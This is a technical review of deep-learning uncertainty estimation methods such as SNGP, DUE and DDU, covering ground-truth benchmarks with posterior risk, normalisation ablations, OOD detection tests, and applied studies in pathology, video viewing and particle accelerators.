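Other choices, such as pretraining, can matter much more. Charpentier and colleagues trained DUE on CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-50. Its average AUROC on five unfamiliar datasets was 81.7% when they had pretrained the network on CIFAR-100 and 90.2% when they had pretrained it on ImageNet. For NatPN's density-based score, the figures were 76.9% and 89.1%. Changing the kernel in DUE's Gaussian process moved its average by less than half a point in a similar test with a ResNet-18. When methods are compared using networks with different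 pretraining, readers can therefore easily mistake better features for a better way of measuring uncertainty.

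## Tests against known true uncertainty

Benchmarks and ablations test how well an uncertainty score predicts things like which dataset an image came from or whether the classifier mislabelled it. Comparing the score with the true epistemic uncertainty would be more direct, but real data don't provide it. For example, a table of diamond prices lists one price per diamond, so it doesn't show how much the price would vary between identical diamonds, which is the aleatoric part. Many functions would also fit the table. How much they disagree about a new diamond, which is the epistemic part, depends on which functions were plausible before anyone saw the data, and nobody knows that for real diamonds.

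*A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by pairing real inputs with generated targets.

### Building data with a known answer

The inputs come from 13 tabular datasets on subjects such as concrete, bicycle rentals and white wine, with between 4 and 21 measurements per row. For each task, Wizgall and colleagues follow four steps:

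1. Discard the original targets and draw a function at random from a known prior.
2. Evaluate the function at the training inputs and add normally distributed noise of known variance.
3. Condition the same prior on these noisy targets. The result is the posterior, a distribution over the functions that remain plausible.
4. Draw 1,000 functions from the posterior and record their values at the test inputs.

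The posterior is correct by construction, because step 3 uses the same prior that produced the function in step 1. The code or the sampling could still introduce errors, so Wizgall and colleagues checked the results. The true value lay in the middle 90% of the recorded values at about 90% of the test inputs, as it should.

The tasks use three priors. A Gaussian process gives functions whose shape depends on a kernel chosen for each dataset, a sum of 200 decision trees gives functions with sudden jumps, and a small neural network with random weights gives smooth ones. Each prior is combined with four patterns of noise and two ways of choosing the training inputs. The training inputs either cover the whole range of the data or leave out the fifth furthest from the centre, in which case about 20% of the test inputs require extrapolation. Across the 13 datasets, this makes 13 × 3 × 4 × 2 = 312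 tasks, each repeated ten times with new random draws.

### Posterior risk

Posterior risk is the average loss of a model's prediction over all the functions that remain plausible. With squared loss, it is

σ²(x) + Var f(x) + (ŷ(x) − m(x))²,

where σ²(x) is the noise variance, f(x) is the value of a plausible function, m(x) is the mean of these values and ŷ(x) is the model's prediction. The noise variance is the aleatoric part. The other two terms add up to the average of (f(x) − ŷ(x))², which is the epistemic part. Var f(x) measures the spread of the plausible functions. The last term, which Wizgall and colleagues call the deployment gap, measures how far the model's prediction is from the best one the data allow.

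Suppose half the plausible functions equal 4 at some input and half equal 6. The best prediction is 5 and the spread is 1. A model that predicts 9 has a deployment gap of 16, so its epistemic uncertainty is 17.

Two common alternatives to this definition are the spread alone and the squared error against the true function. The spread is 1 whether the model predicts 5 or 9, so it doesn't reflect a bad prediction. The squared error doesn't account for luck. If the true value is 6, a model that happens to predict 6 scores 0, even though the data supported 4 equally well. Under posterior risk, its epistemic uncertainty is 2.

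The deployment gap is hard for any method to estimate, since a model with access to m(x) could just predict m(x). Wizgall and colleagues therefore also compare each method's estimates with the spread alone.

### Seventeen methods on 312 tasks

The tests compare 17 methods by rank correlation, which is 1 when a method puts the test inputs in the same order as the true epistemic uncertainty and 0 when the two orders are unrelated. The methods' average correlations range from 0.16 to 0.69. When aleatoric uncertainty counts too, the two best methods are a regression version of SNGP and a variational Gaussian process, which summarises the training data with inducing points as DUE does but works on the raw measurements. For epistemic uncertainty alone, these two and an exact Gaussian process are the top three under every prior.

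SNGP's uncertainty estimates have a correlation of 0.65 with the true uncertainty. If the two were jointly normal, the estimates would correctly order about 73% of pairs of inputs by uncertainty. This is the most direct evidence that SNGP's variance measures epistemic uncertainty. The ranking of methods hardly changes when the training data leave out the outer fifth of the inputs.

These tasks suit distance-based methods, however. The exact Gaussian process uses no neural network, so straight-line distance between the raw measurements, each suitably scaled, was already a good guide to the true uncertainty. Pixel distance is a much worse guide to what an image shows. The choice of prior also slightly favours similar methods. Those based on Gaussian processes have an average rank of 4.0 when a Gaussian process generated the data and 4.6 otherwise.

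Every method's estimates match the spread of plausible functions better than they match posterior risk. This is unsurprising for SNGP, because its variance formula has no term for prediction bias. All the methods poorly match the squared error against the true function.

Mukhoti and colleagues had argued that SNGP cannot separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. The regression version estimates the noise with a separate output. Its two uncertainty estimates have a correlation of 0.46, but the true noise variance and the true spread are also correlated, at 0.42, so the estimates' correlation does not show a failure to separate them. Noisy targets give less information about the function, so both kinds of uncertainty tend to be high in the same places.

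The comparison does not include DUQ, DUE or DDU. DUQ and DDU need classes, but all the tasks are regression. DEUP, the method for predicting a model's error that Postels and colleagues mentioned, is one of the two worst methods in the comparison. The version tested trains a second network to predict the squared error directly from the input, without using a density, so its result is little evidence about combining DDU's density and entropy.

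### SNGP against deep kernel learning

Like SNGP, deep kernel learning puts a Gaussian process on top of learned features, but the correlation between its uncertainty estimate and posterior risk is only 0.38. Spectral normalisation, which SNGP has and deep kernel learning does not, might explain the difference.

But the two also differ in other ways. The deep kernel learning network has no residual connections. It compresses its input to between two and eight features, often fewer than the number of measurements, so it maps some different inputs to the same features. Wizgall and colleagues also train it by maximising the marginal likelihood, which rewards moving the features of training inputs closer together, whereas SNGP minimises an ordinary prediction loss with a small penalty on the output weights. Any of these differences could explain part of the gap.

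### Normalisation against weight decay

Wizgall and colleagues tested normalisation more cleanly in a separate experiment. They took eight methods that use the same kind of residual network and trained three versions of each: the original, one with spectral normalisation, and one with strong weight decay, which shrinks all the weights during training. If normalisation helped only by restraining the weights, weight decay should help too. They tuned each version separately, choosing a normalisation bound between 0.5 and 3.

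They also measured how well each network preserved distance. For 20,000 random pairs of test inputs, they computed the distance between the two inputs and the distance between their features, then took the rank correlation between these distances over the closest quarter of the pairs. Normalisation raised the correlation by 0.21 on average, and weight decay raised it by 0.01.

The table gives the change from the original network. The last column is the prediction error of the normalised network divided by that of the original.

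| Method | Distance preservation, normalised | Correlation with posterior risk, normalised | Correlation with posterior risk, weight decay | Error ratio, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer Laplace | +0.172 | +0.103 | +0.049 | 0.48 |
| Laplace with a prior on functions | +0.155 | +0.108 | +0.046 | 0.38 |
| DEUP | +0.345 | +0.108 | +0.020 | 0.44 |
| Evidential regression | +0.184 | +0.109 | +0.023 | 0.48 |
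| SWAG | +0.237 | −0.080 | −0.016 | 0.62 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | +0.244 | −0.006 | −0.020 | 0.83 |
| Deep ensemble | +0.179 | +0.002 | −0.001 | 0.78 |
| Bagging | +0.150 | −0.026 | −0.035 | 0.75 |

The first four methods compute epistemic uncertainty from the features of one network, and normalisation improves all of them by 0.10 to 0.11. Evidential regression trains a network to output both kinds of uncertainty directly. The last four methods use disagreement between several networks or several versions of one. SWAG samples networks from the end of a training run, and bagging trains each member of an ensemble on a different part of the data. Normalisation preserves distance in these networks too, but it does not improve their uncertainty estimates, and it makes SWAG's worse. This makes sense if disagreement doesn't depend on how far apart the features are.

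The large drop in prediction error could explain part of the improvement, by making posterior risk easier to track. A more accurate model has a smaller deployment gap, so its posterior risk is closer to the spread, which all the methods track better. But the spread doesn't depend on the model, and the correlation with it also rose for the first four methods, by 0.08 to 0.26.

The bi-Lipschitz theorem does not explain these gains, because it does not guarantee that these networks preserve distance. The input layer has no residual path, and each block applies a ReLU after adding its input back, which can map different inputs to the same output whatever the bound. The networks still preserved distance better in practice.

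### Does distance preservation cause the improvement?

Wizgall and colleagues tested whether normalisation helps only by preserving distance. They used a mediation analysis, a regression that tests whether one change acts through another. If normalisation helps only in this way, two networks whose distance preservation rose by the same amount should improve equally, whether the change came from normalisation or weight decay. Normalisation should then have no effect of its own in a regression that includes distance preservation.

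For each trained network, they regressed the change in correlation with the spread on the changes in distance preservation, prediction error and depth, and on whether the network had normalisation or weight decay. For last-layer Laplace, a one standard deviation larger increase in distance preservation went with a 0.40 standard deviation larger improvement in correlation, and normalisation had a coefficient of 0.00. For the version with a prior on functions, the coefficients were 0.51 for distance preservation and −0.08 for normalisation. Lower prediction error also contributed in both cases, but less. Across all eight methods, the coefficient of normalisation fell from 0.11 to 0.01 once the regression included the other changes.

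Normalisation and distance preservation rise together, so their effects are hard to separate in such a regression. Wizgall and colleagues therefore repeated it using only the normalised networks. The relationship held for the two Laplace methods, with coefficients of 0.44 and 0.64. It did not hold for DEUP or evidential regression, whose gains must have another cause, perhaps the better fit.

This is good evidence that distance preservation matters for Laplace methods, and SNGP's variance is also a Laplace approximation on the last layer. But the evidence is observational, because nobody varied distance preservation while holding everything else fixed. Normalised networks also ended up deeper after tuning. With a prior on functions, they averaged 2.6 residual blocks, compared with 1.4 in the original networks.

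Depth matters because each block can distort distances further. Among the original networks, deeper ones preserved distance less well, with a rank correlation of −0.57 within datasets. Wizgall and colleagues suggest that normalisation might therefore be even more important in larger networks. For density methods, the image ablations offer little support for this, since normalisation barely changed DDU's results on a ResNet-18, which is deeper than any network here. It seems more likely that preserving distance helps when distances between the raw inputs are already meaningful.

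The normalised Laplace methods came close to SNGP in this experiment. This suggests that much of SNGP's advantage over ordinary networks comes from its learned features rather than the random Fourier features in its output layer, and that a simpler output layer may do nearly as well.

### Red wine and white wine

Wizgall and colleagues also used the white-wine tasks to test OOD detection. They trained each method on white wines, then measured how well its epistemic uncertainty separated red wines from held-out white wines. The same 11 chemical properties are measured for both kinds.

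Red wines are far from white wines, so Mahalanobis distance separates them almost perfectly without any model of wine quality. To remove this shortcut, Wizgall and colleagues sorted the wines into 20 bins by their Mahalanobis distance from the training data and kept equal numbers of red and white wines from each bin, which left an average of 134 wines of each colour. A score that measures only this distance should now have an AUROC of about 0.5.

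| Score | All wines | Distance-matched wines |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.982 | 0.537 |
| Exact Gaussian process | 0.979 | 0.566 |
| SNGP | 0.976 | 0.547 |
| Deep kernel learning | 0.867 | 0.469 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 0.933 | 0.424 |
| Last-layer Laplace, normalised | 0.982 | 0.580 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.968 | 0.666 |
| Classifier trained to tell red from white | 0.997 | 0.954 |

SNGP scores a high 0.976, but simple distance scores 0.982. After matching, SNGP does little better than chance and the ensemble leads. The matched wines are still easy to tell apart, as the classifier's 0.954 shows. The red wines have much less sulphur dioxide than the white ones, and higher acidity and pH.

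True uncertainty is higher on the matched red wines than on the white ones, so a low AUROC is not the correct result. In the tasks with a Gaussian process prior, where the posterior has an exact formula, the true spread is 1.36 times as high on the red wines. The median uncertainty is 1.49 times as high for the ensemble, 1.27 times for the exact Gaussian process, 1.05 times for the variational Gaussian process and only 0.85 times for SNGP. The variational Gaussian process uses the same kind of kernel as the exact one, so its approximations may be why its uncertainty barely rises. SNGP's approximations may also explain why its uncertainty falls.

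However, SNGP's uncertainty tracks the true spread better than the ensemble's once the effect of Mahalanobis distance is removed, with a rank correlation of 0.76 compared with 0.37. SNGP gets the variation among white wines mostly right but misses the increase for red ones, whereas the ensemble captures the increase but gets the variation among white wines mostly wrong.

Which method looks best therefore depends on the test. On all the wines, the methods' ranking by OOD detection correlates at 0.78 with their ranking against posterior risk. On the matched wines, the correlation falls to 0.28 (95% interval 0.04 to 0.50). *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) makes the more general point that an AUROC for OOD detection depends on both the quality of the uncertainty measure and the kind of shift in the test. One pair of datasets with 134 matched wines of each colour can't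 show how often simple distance explains a high AUROC. But a comparison with Mahalanobis distance on the raw inputs takes little work and would be sensible whenever the inputs are tabular.

### Why perfect epistemic uncertainty can fail at OOD detection

In the tasks with a Gaussian process prior, the true spread separates the matched red wines from the white ones with an AUROC of only 0.643. A perfect estimate of the spread would therefore do no better than the ensemble, which reached 0.645 on the same tasks, and far worse than the classifier. Any difference between the two groups can help detect red wine, but epistemic uncertainty depends only on differences that affect the prediction.

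Li and colleagues argued in 2025 that uncertainty and OOD detection answer different questions. One of their arguments is that as training data grows, a model becomes certain of its weights and its epistemic uncertainty shrinks towards zero, but unfamiliar inputs still exist. To illustrate this, they used three classes of image to fit a last layer on a ResNet-18's features, with a Laplace approximation for that layer. OOD detection got worse as they added training data.

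The argument applies to models with a fixed number of weights, such as SNGP. It is weaker for DUE, whose variance stays high in a gap in the training data no matter how much data lies elsewhere.

Li and colleagues also show that a more accurate density can be worse at detecting unfamiliar values. Suppose familiar values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and unfamiliar ones have mean 2. Scoring values by how improbable they are under the correct familiar density gives an AUROC of 0.855. Wrongly assuming that the familiar values centre on a large negative number raises it to 0.921, because the score then increases with the value. The correct density does worse because it also gives high scores to low values, which are rare but familiar.

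They found the same effect in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They fitted one Gaussian per class to its features, as DDU does, then gradually replaced the estimated covariances with the identity matrix. OOD detection steadily improved even as the density fitted the familiar data less well.

### Regret on photographs with many labels

Paplhám and colleagues offer a test of epistemic uncertainty for classification. They define this uncertainty as regret, the expected loss of the model's prediction minus that of the best possible prediction. Calculating regret requires the true class probabilities, which they estimate from datasets where many people labelled each image. CIFAR-10H, for example, has about 50 labels for every CIFAR-10 test image. If 90% of people see a cat and the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.55, its regret under the log loss is 0.29.

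Like the squared error that Wizgall and colleagues reject as a definition, regret measures error against one truth, so a prediction that is right by luck counts as certain. Regret also includes errors caused by the network's limitations rather than by a lack of data. But it doesn't require inventing a prior, and it works on real photographs.

Paplhám and colleagues ranked 14 methods by how well their epistemic scores identified images with high regret, and again by how well they detected OOD images. On CIFAR-10H, the two rankings correlated at 0.18 when the OOD images resembled the training data and 0.04 when they did not. Repeating the regret test with new random seeds gave almost the same ranking, with a correlation of 0.93, so noise alone does not explain the disagreement. For estimating age from photographs of faces, the corresponding correlations were higher, at 0.64 and 0.47.

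Even the true regret is not the best score for every task. When Paplhám and colleagues used it to choose images for labelling, it was usually no better than random choice on seven image datasets, though it did help on the faces. It is also the wrong score for ranking predictions by how likely they are to be wrong. Suppose people split evenly on whether a photograph shows a cat or a dog, and the model predicts exactly that split. Its regret is zero, but its answer is wrong half the time. On a second photograph everyone sees a cat, and the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.55. Its regret is 0.60, but its answer is right. A perfect epistemic score would be higher for the second photograph, even though the model is more likely to be wrong on the first. Paplhám and colleagues prove that the best score for limiting expected loss is the sum of the true aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty.

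Their results on CIFAR-10H include SNGP and DDU. They discarded the most uncertain images first and averaged the regret of the rest over all rejection rates, scaled so that 0 is perfect and 1 is random:

| Method | Epistemic score | Aleatoric score |
|---|---|---|
| Evidential network | 0.153 | 0.152 |
| SNGP | 0.370 | 0.338 |
| DDU | 0.438 | 0.520 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.478 | 0.450 |

Both single-network methods beat the ensemble here with their epistemic scores. SNGP does well on this test and the one by Wizgall and colleagues, although it did poorly at OOD detection in the benchmark by Hofman and colleagues. The evidential network is the best of the 14 methods here, but evidential regression was one of the two worst in the regression tasks. A good result on one kind of data therefore does not guarantee a good result on another.

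For all 14 methods except DDU, the aleatoric score identified regret at least slightly better than the epistemic score did. DDU's feature density also ranked expected loss better than its softmax entropy did, at 0.479 against 0.552 on the same scale. This agrees with DDU's success at finding errors in everyday photographs, and it suggests that density adds information that entropy lacks when the images are familiar. CIFAR-10H contains no shifted images, so the result doesn't contradict the poor error ranking that Postels and colleagues found for density on corrupted images.

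## Applied studies in medical imaging and other fields

In applied work, distribution shift comes from a new laboratory, instrument or group of patients, and nobody controls its severity. Applied studies usually compare these methods with an ordinary network and Monte Carlo dropout rather than deep ensembles, which often require too much compute.

### Microscope images from other laboratories

In *Uncertainty-Aware Image Classification in Biomedical Imaging Using Spectral-Normalized Neural Gaussian Processes*, Meleti and Nirschl (2026) trained ResNet-18 networks on two image datasets, one of white blood cells and one of brain sections with amyloid plaques, the protein deposits found in Alzheimer's disease. They compared SNGP with a plain network and with dropout averaged over ten passes.

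SNGP was almost as accurate as the plain network and dropout, and almost as fast as the plain network. On held-out blood cells it classified 98.1% of images correctly, against 98.4% for the other two methods, and on plaques all three reached 98.5%. Prediction on blood cells took 0.213 milliseconds with SNGP, 0.191 with the plain network and 1.460 with dropout.

Meleti and Nirschl then measured how well each method separated held-out images from images in other datasets. They scored each image by its highest class probability, where a low value means high uncertainty. In SNGP, this probability can reflect distance from the training data because the standard implementation uses the Gaussian process variance to shrink the class scores, as *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* explains. The table gives the AUROC for eight of the 12 pairs of datasets.

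| Trained on | Tested on | Plain network | Dropout | SNGP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood cells | Blood cells, another laboratory | 0.957 | 0.959 | 0.981 |
| Blood cells | Brain plaques | 0.613 | 0.622 | 0.992 |
| Blood cells | Colorectal tissue | 0.394 | 0.405 | 0.998 |
| Blood cells | Heart tissue | 0.386 | 0.495 | 1.000 |
| Brain plaques | Brain plaques, another dataset | 0.464 | 0.467 | 0.448 |
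| Brain plaques | Blood cells | 0.497 | 0.499 | 0.856 |
| Brain plaques | Colorectal tissue | 0.664 | 0.666 | 0.845 |
| Brain plaques | Heart tissue | 0.857 | 0.858 | 0.961 |

SNGP has a large advantage when the test images show a different subject from the training images. The plain network trained on blood cells was usually more confident about heart tissue than about blood cells, while SNGP separated the two perfectly. SNGP also led on the four pairs left out of the table.

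But 10 of the 12 tests use images of a different subject, such as heart tissue given to a blood-cell classifier, which is unlikely to happen in a laboratory. Only two tests keep the task and change the source of the images, although a change of source is the more common problem. SNGP's lead over the plain network shrinks to 0.024 on one of these, and all three methods do slightly worse than chance on the other. Meleti and Nirschl suggest that this is because the two plaque datasets are very similar, and a standard measure of the difference between image collections supports this.

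When the task stays the same, a high AUROC isn't necessarily good. If uncertainty scores follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.981 means that a threshold flagging 5% of familiar blood cells would flag about 90% of those from the other laboratory. Those flags are a nuisance if the classifier gets most of the other laboratory's cells right. Likewise, low uncertainty on the second plaque dataset is appropriate if the classifier still works there. Meleti and Nirschl report accuracy only for the datasets they trained on, so their results don't show whether the uncertainty scores are appropriate in either case.

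### Lung-cancer slides from a different programme

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing trust in non-small cell lung cancer diagnosis*, measured accuracy after a natural shift. They trained Inception-v3, a standard image network, to distinguish two types of lung cancer on microscope slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a US research collection. They then tested it on 1,306 slides from a separate US programme. Each slide is too large to process at once, so the network classifies small tiles and averages the results.

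For patients from the original collection, SNGP raised accuracy from 84.3% to 87.5%. On the second programme's slides, SNGP's accuracy was 7.2% higher than the plain network's and 4.9% higher than dropout's. SNGP also beat a Bayesian last layer, which treats only the output weights as uncertain.

The full system, TRUECAM, adds two components to SNGP. One discards tiles that look equally typical of both cancers. The other is conformal prediction, which outputs a set of possible diagnoses that should contain the true one at a chosen rate.

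As Zhang and colleagues excluded more of the second programme's most uncertain slides, accuracy on the rest improved. This is evidence that the uncertainty score ranks errors under a natural shift, and such evidence is rare in this literature. However, the score they used for these networks came from the class probabilities, because it had detected unfamiliar slides better than the Gaussian process uncertainty had (an AUROC of 0.960 against 0.910). The result therefore supports SNGP's probabilities more than its variance. Zhang and colleagues could not identify what had caused the shift.

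The order of the two scores reversed when TRUECAM used features from foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on many pathology slides. With UNI, the Gaussian process uncertainty reached 0.983 and the probability score 0.967; with CONCH, they reached 0.993 and 0.854. Zhang and colleagues suggest that distance is more informative when the features are better, which fits the large effect of pretraining on DUE and NatPN. This result has little to do with normalising the feature extractor, since TRUECAM normalises only the smaller network that combines the foundation model's features.

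To catch 98% of the unfamiliar slides, the Inception-v3 version had to reject 13.1% of the valid ones. Zhang and colleagues also report that without detection, the diagnosis sets contained the right answer only 47.7% of the time, against a target of 95%. The shortfall reflects the test set rather than a breakdown of conformal prediction. Half the slides were unfamiliar and had no right answer, so meeting the target on the other half would give 47.5% overall. Detection raised the rate to 93.1%, about what one would expect from removing 98% of the unfamiliar slides and 13.1% of the others.

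### Appending the input to the features

Most of the methods described so far rely on residual connections to keep different inputs apart. *Efficient Analytic Uncertainty Quantification for Multi-Modal Regression* (2026), from researchers at Google and Google DeepMind, offers an alternative. Its method predicts quantities such as how much of a short video someone will watch. "Multi-modal" here means that the distribution of the predicted quantity has several peaks, as when many people either skip a video or finish it.

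The paper describes a normalised residual network, along with a version that appends the raw input x to the learned features f(x):

φ(x) = [f(x), x].

The squared distance between two such vectors is

‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖² = ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖² + ‖x − x′‖².

The first term on the right cannot be negative, so the features are always at least as far apart as the inputs. This rules out collapse for any f. In the earlier two-attribute problem, a network that keeps only x₁ maps (1, 0) and (1, 1000) to the same feature. Appending the input turns their features into (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1000), which are 1,000 apart.

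If f is also L-Lipschitz, the upper factor is √(1 + L²). With L = 1, the distortion is at most 1.41, compared with 81 for four residual blocks at α = 0.5. However, the method keeps all the faults of the raw distance, so it suits inputs whose raw distances are already meaningful. For photographs, it would put thousands of pixel values back into a representation meant to improve on them.

Spectral normalisation gives only the upper bound needed for a network to be bi-Lipschitz, though the paper assumes it gives both bounds. The network in the experiments also narrows from 256 units to 64, so its learned part cannot be bi-Lipschitz over all possible inputs. Appending the input repairs the argument because it supplies the lower bound without relying on normalisation.

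From this assumption, the paper derives a guarantee that uncertainty grows with distance. Its output layer treats the final weights as random with covariance S, so the variance of the output is φ(x)ᵀSφ(x). If R is the length of the longest training feature vector and c₁ is the lower factor, an input at distance d from the nearest training input has a variance of at least

λ_min(S)(c₁d − R)²

once d exceeds R/c₁, where λ_min(S) is the smallest eigenvalue of S.

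The guarantee covers only inputs far outside the data, because this variance depends on distance from the origin. Suppose φ(x) = x and the training inputs are −2 and 2. The variance is 4S at both training points but zero midway between them, at x = 0, where a Gaussian process with the usual kernel would have high variance. Preserving distance in the features therefore doesn't make this output layer distance aware.

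### What the regression tests found

The experiments used two datasets on short-video viewing, WeChat and KuaiRec, and one on Uber rides. On KuaiRec, appending the input lowered the average negative log-probability of the answers from 1.404 to 1.372 and the calibration error from 0.017 to 0.012. It also lowered the negative log-probability from 1.405 to 1.394 in a version with no uncertainty about the weights, so some of the benefit came from better predictions. The comparison provides little evidence about collapse, because both versions had normalisation and it did not measure the detection of unfamiliar inputs.

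These experiments do include ensembles. The single network that predicts quantiles (the values below which given shares of answers should fall) had a lower negative log-probability than an ensemble of five quantile networks on all three datasets:

| Dataset | Single network | Ensemble of five |
|---|---|---|
| WeChat | 1.962 | 1.997 |
| KuaiRec | 1.372 | 1.386 |
| Uber | 1.783 | 2.128 |

With an output that assigns probabilities to ranges of values, the ensemble was slightly better on WeChat, at 1.898 against 1.919. SNGP with this type of output reached 1.789 on Uber, nearly the same as the new method's 1.784, which suggests that the form of the output mattered more on Uber than the choice between the two uncertainty layers.

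The evidence on distribution shift is more limited. In a synthetic example, uncertainty rose outside the training range. On WeChat, average epistemic uncertainty was highest for users with fewer than 20 past interactions and fell steadily as their history grew. Epistemic uncertainty should fall with more data, but new users are a familiar kind of input, so this result does little to test distribution shift. The paper also does not report whether predictions for new users were more often wrong when their uncertainty was higher.

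In active learning, selecting examples by epistemic uncertainty alone did slightly worse on both video datasets than selecting 43% more examples at random. Adding a small weight on aleatoric uncertainty made it slightly better on both. A random baseline with the same number of examples would have shown how much the selection method contributed.

### Particle stability at the Large Hadron Collider

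*Flexible Spectral-Normalized Neural Gaussian Process for Dynamic Aperture Prediction* (El-Bachir, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a failure of DDU. Physicists at CERN simulate which particles will stay in the accelerator's beam. These simulations are slow, so a network that predicts the outcome and estimates how uncertain each prediction is could show which simulations are worth running.

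The training set contained about 1.07 million simulated particles, each described by 157 numbers, and the test set contained another 132,000. The comparison covered DDU, Monte Carlo dropout and an extended SNGP that adds learned noise and tunes several of its settings during training. It left out deep ensembles because they required too much computation.

DDU did slightly better than the other methods on the full test set, with an accuracy of 97.0%, against 96.8% for the extended SNGP and 96.1% for dropout, and the lowest calibration error, 0.016. But it looked worse in uncertainty maps for three accelerator configurations. In two of them, DDU was more uncertain throughout the stable region than in the unstable one, and El-Bachir and colleagues judged its map of the third unreliable. The extended SNGP was uncertain mostly near the boundary between the regions, as they had hoped.

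This comparison is partly unfair to DDU, because particles near the boundary are ambiguous and DDU is designed to measure ambiguity with softmax entropy, not density. High uncertainty across the whole stable region is harder to justify, since the training set contains 475,000 stable particles.

El-Bachir and colleagues blame the single Gaussian that DDU fits to each class. The network's shape may have made the problem worse, because its last block has only four units. If one class's features are twice as spread out as the other's in all four dimensions, the negative log density at its centre is 2.8 higher, so even its most typical members are scored as less familiar. Reducing 157 inputs to four features also makes some collapse unavoidable, and the shortcuts around each block are learned layers that can discard information too. Appending the input to the features would avoid the collapse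 but would not correct the unequal spread.

The evidence against DDU consists of three maps from one training run. The experiment also included no deliberate distribution shift, so it doesn't show how either method would respond to a changed accelerator.

### Which component did the work?

If TRUECAM makes fewer mistakes than another finished system on slides from a hospital's own scanner, the hospital has good reason to use it, even without knowing which parts account for the improvement. A developer with a different network needs to know which parts to copy, and comparing whole systems doesn't show that.

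TRUECAM's gains are hard to attribute to SNGP alone. An earlier version of the study, *Implementing Trust in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer Diagnosis* (2025), tested detection of unfamiliar slides using cancers of other organs. The plain network achieved an AUROC of 0.876, SNGP 0.898, and SNGP with ambiguous tiles removed 0.949. Removing those tiles therefore increased AUROC by more than twice as much as SNGP did.

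The 2026 version used a different set of unfamiliar slides, and SNGP seems to have mattered more there. With the threshold set so that 90% of flagged slides were unfamiliar, the full method detected 91.9% of the unfamiliar slides, only 5.8% more than SNGP without the tile filter. The plain network could not reach that precision at any threshold. The filter groups tiles by SNGP's features, so its contribution is not independent of SNGP's.

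SNGP's gains with the standard Inception-v3 are even harder to attribute to distance preservation, because that network has no residual connections, and without them spectral normalisation does not, in theory, prevent collapse. The gains could come from the Gaussian process output layer or from the limit that normalisation places on the weights. Repeating Liu and colleagues' comparison of four networks, with and without each component, on slides from a new hospital would help to separate these explanations.
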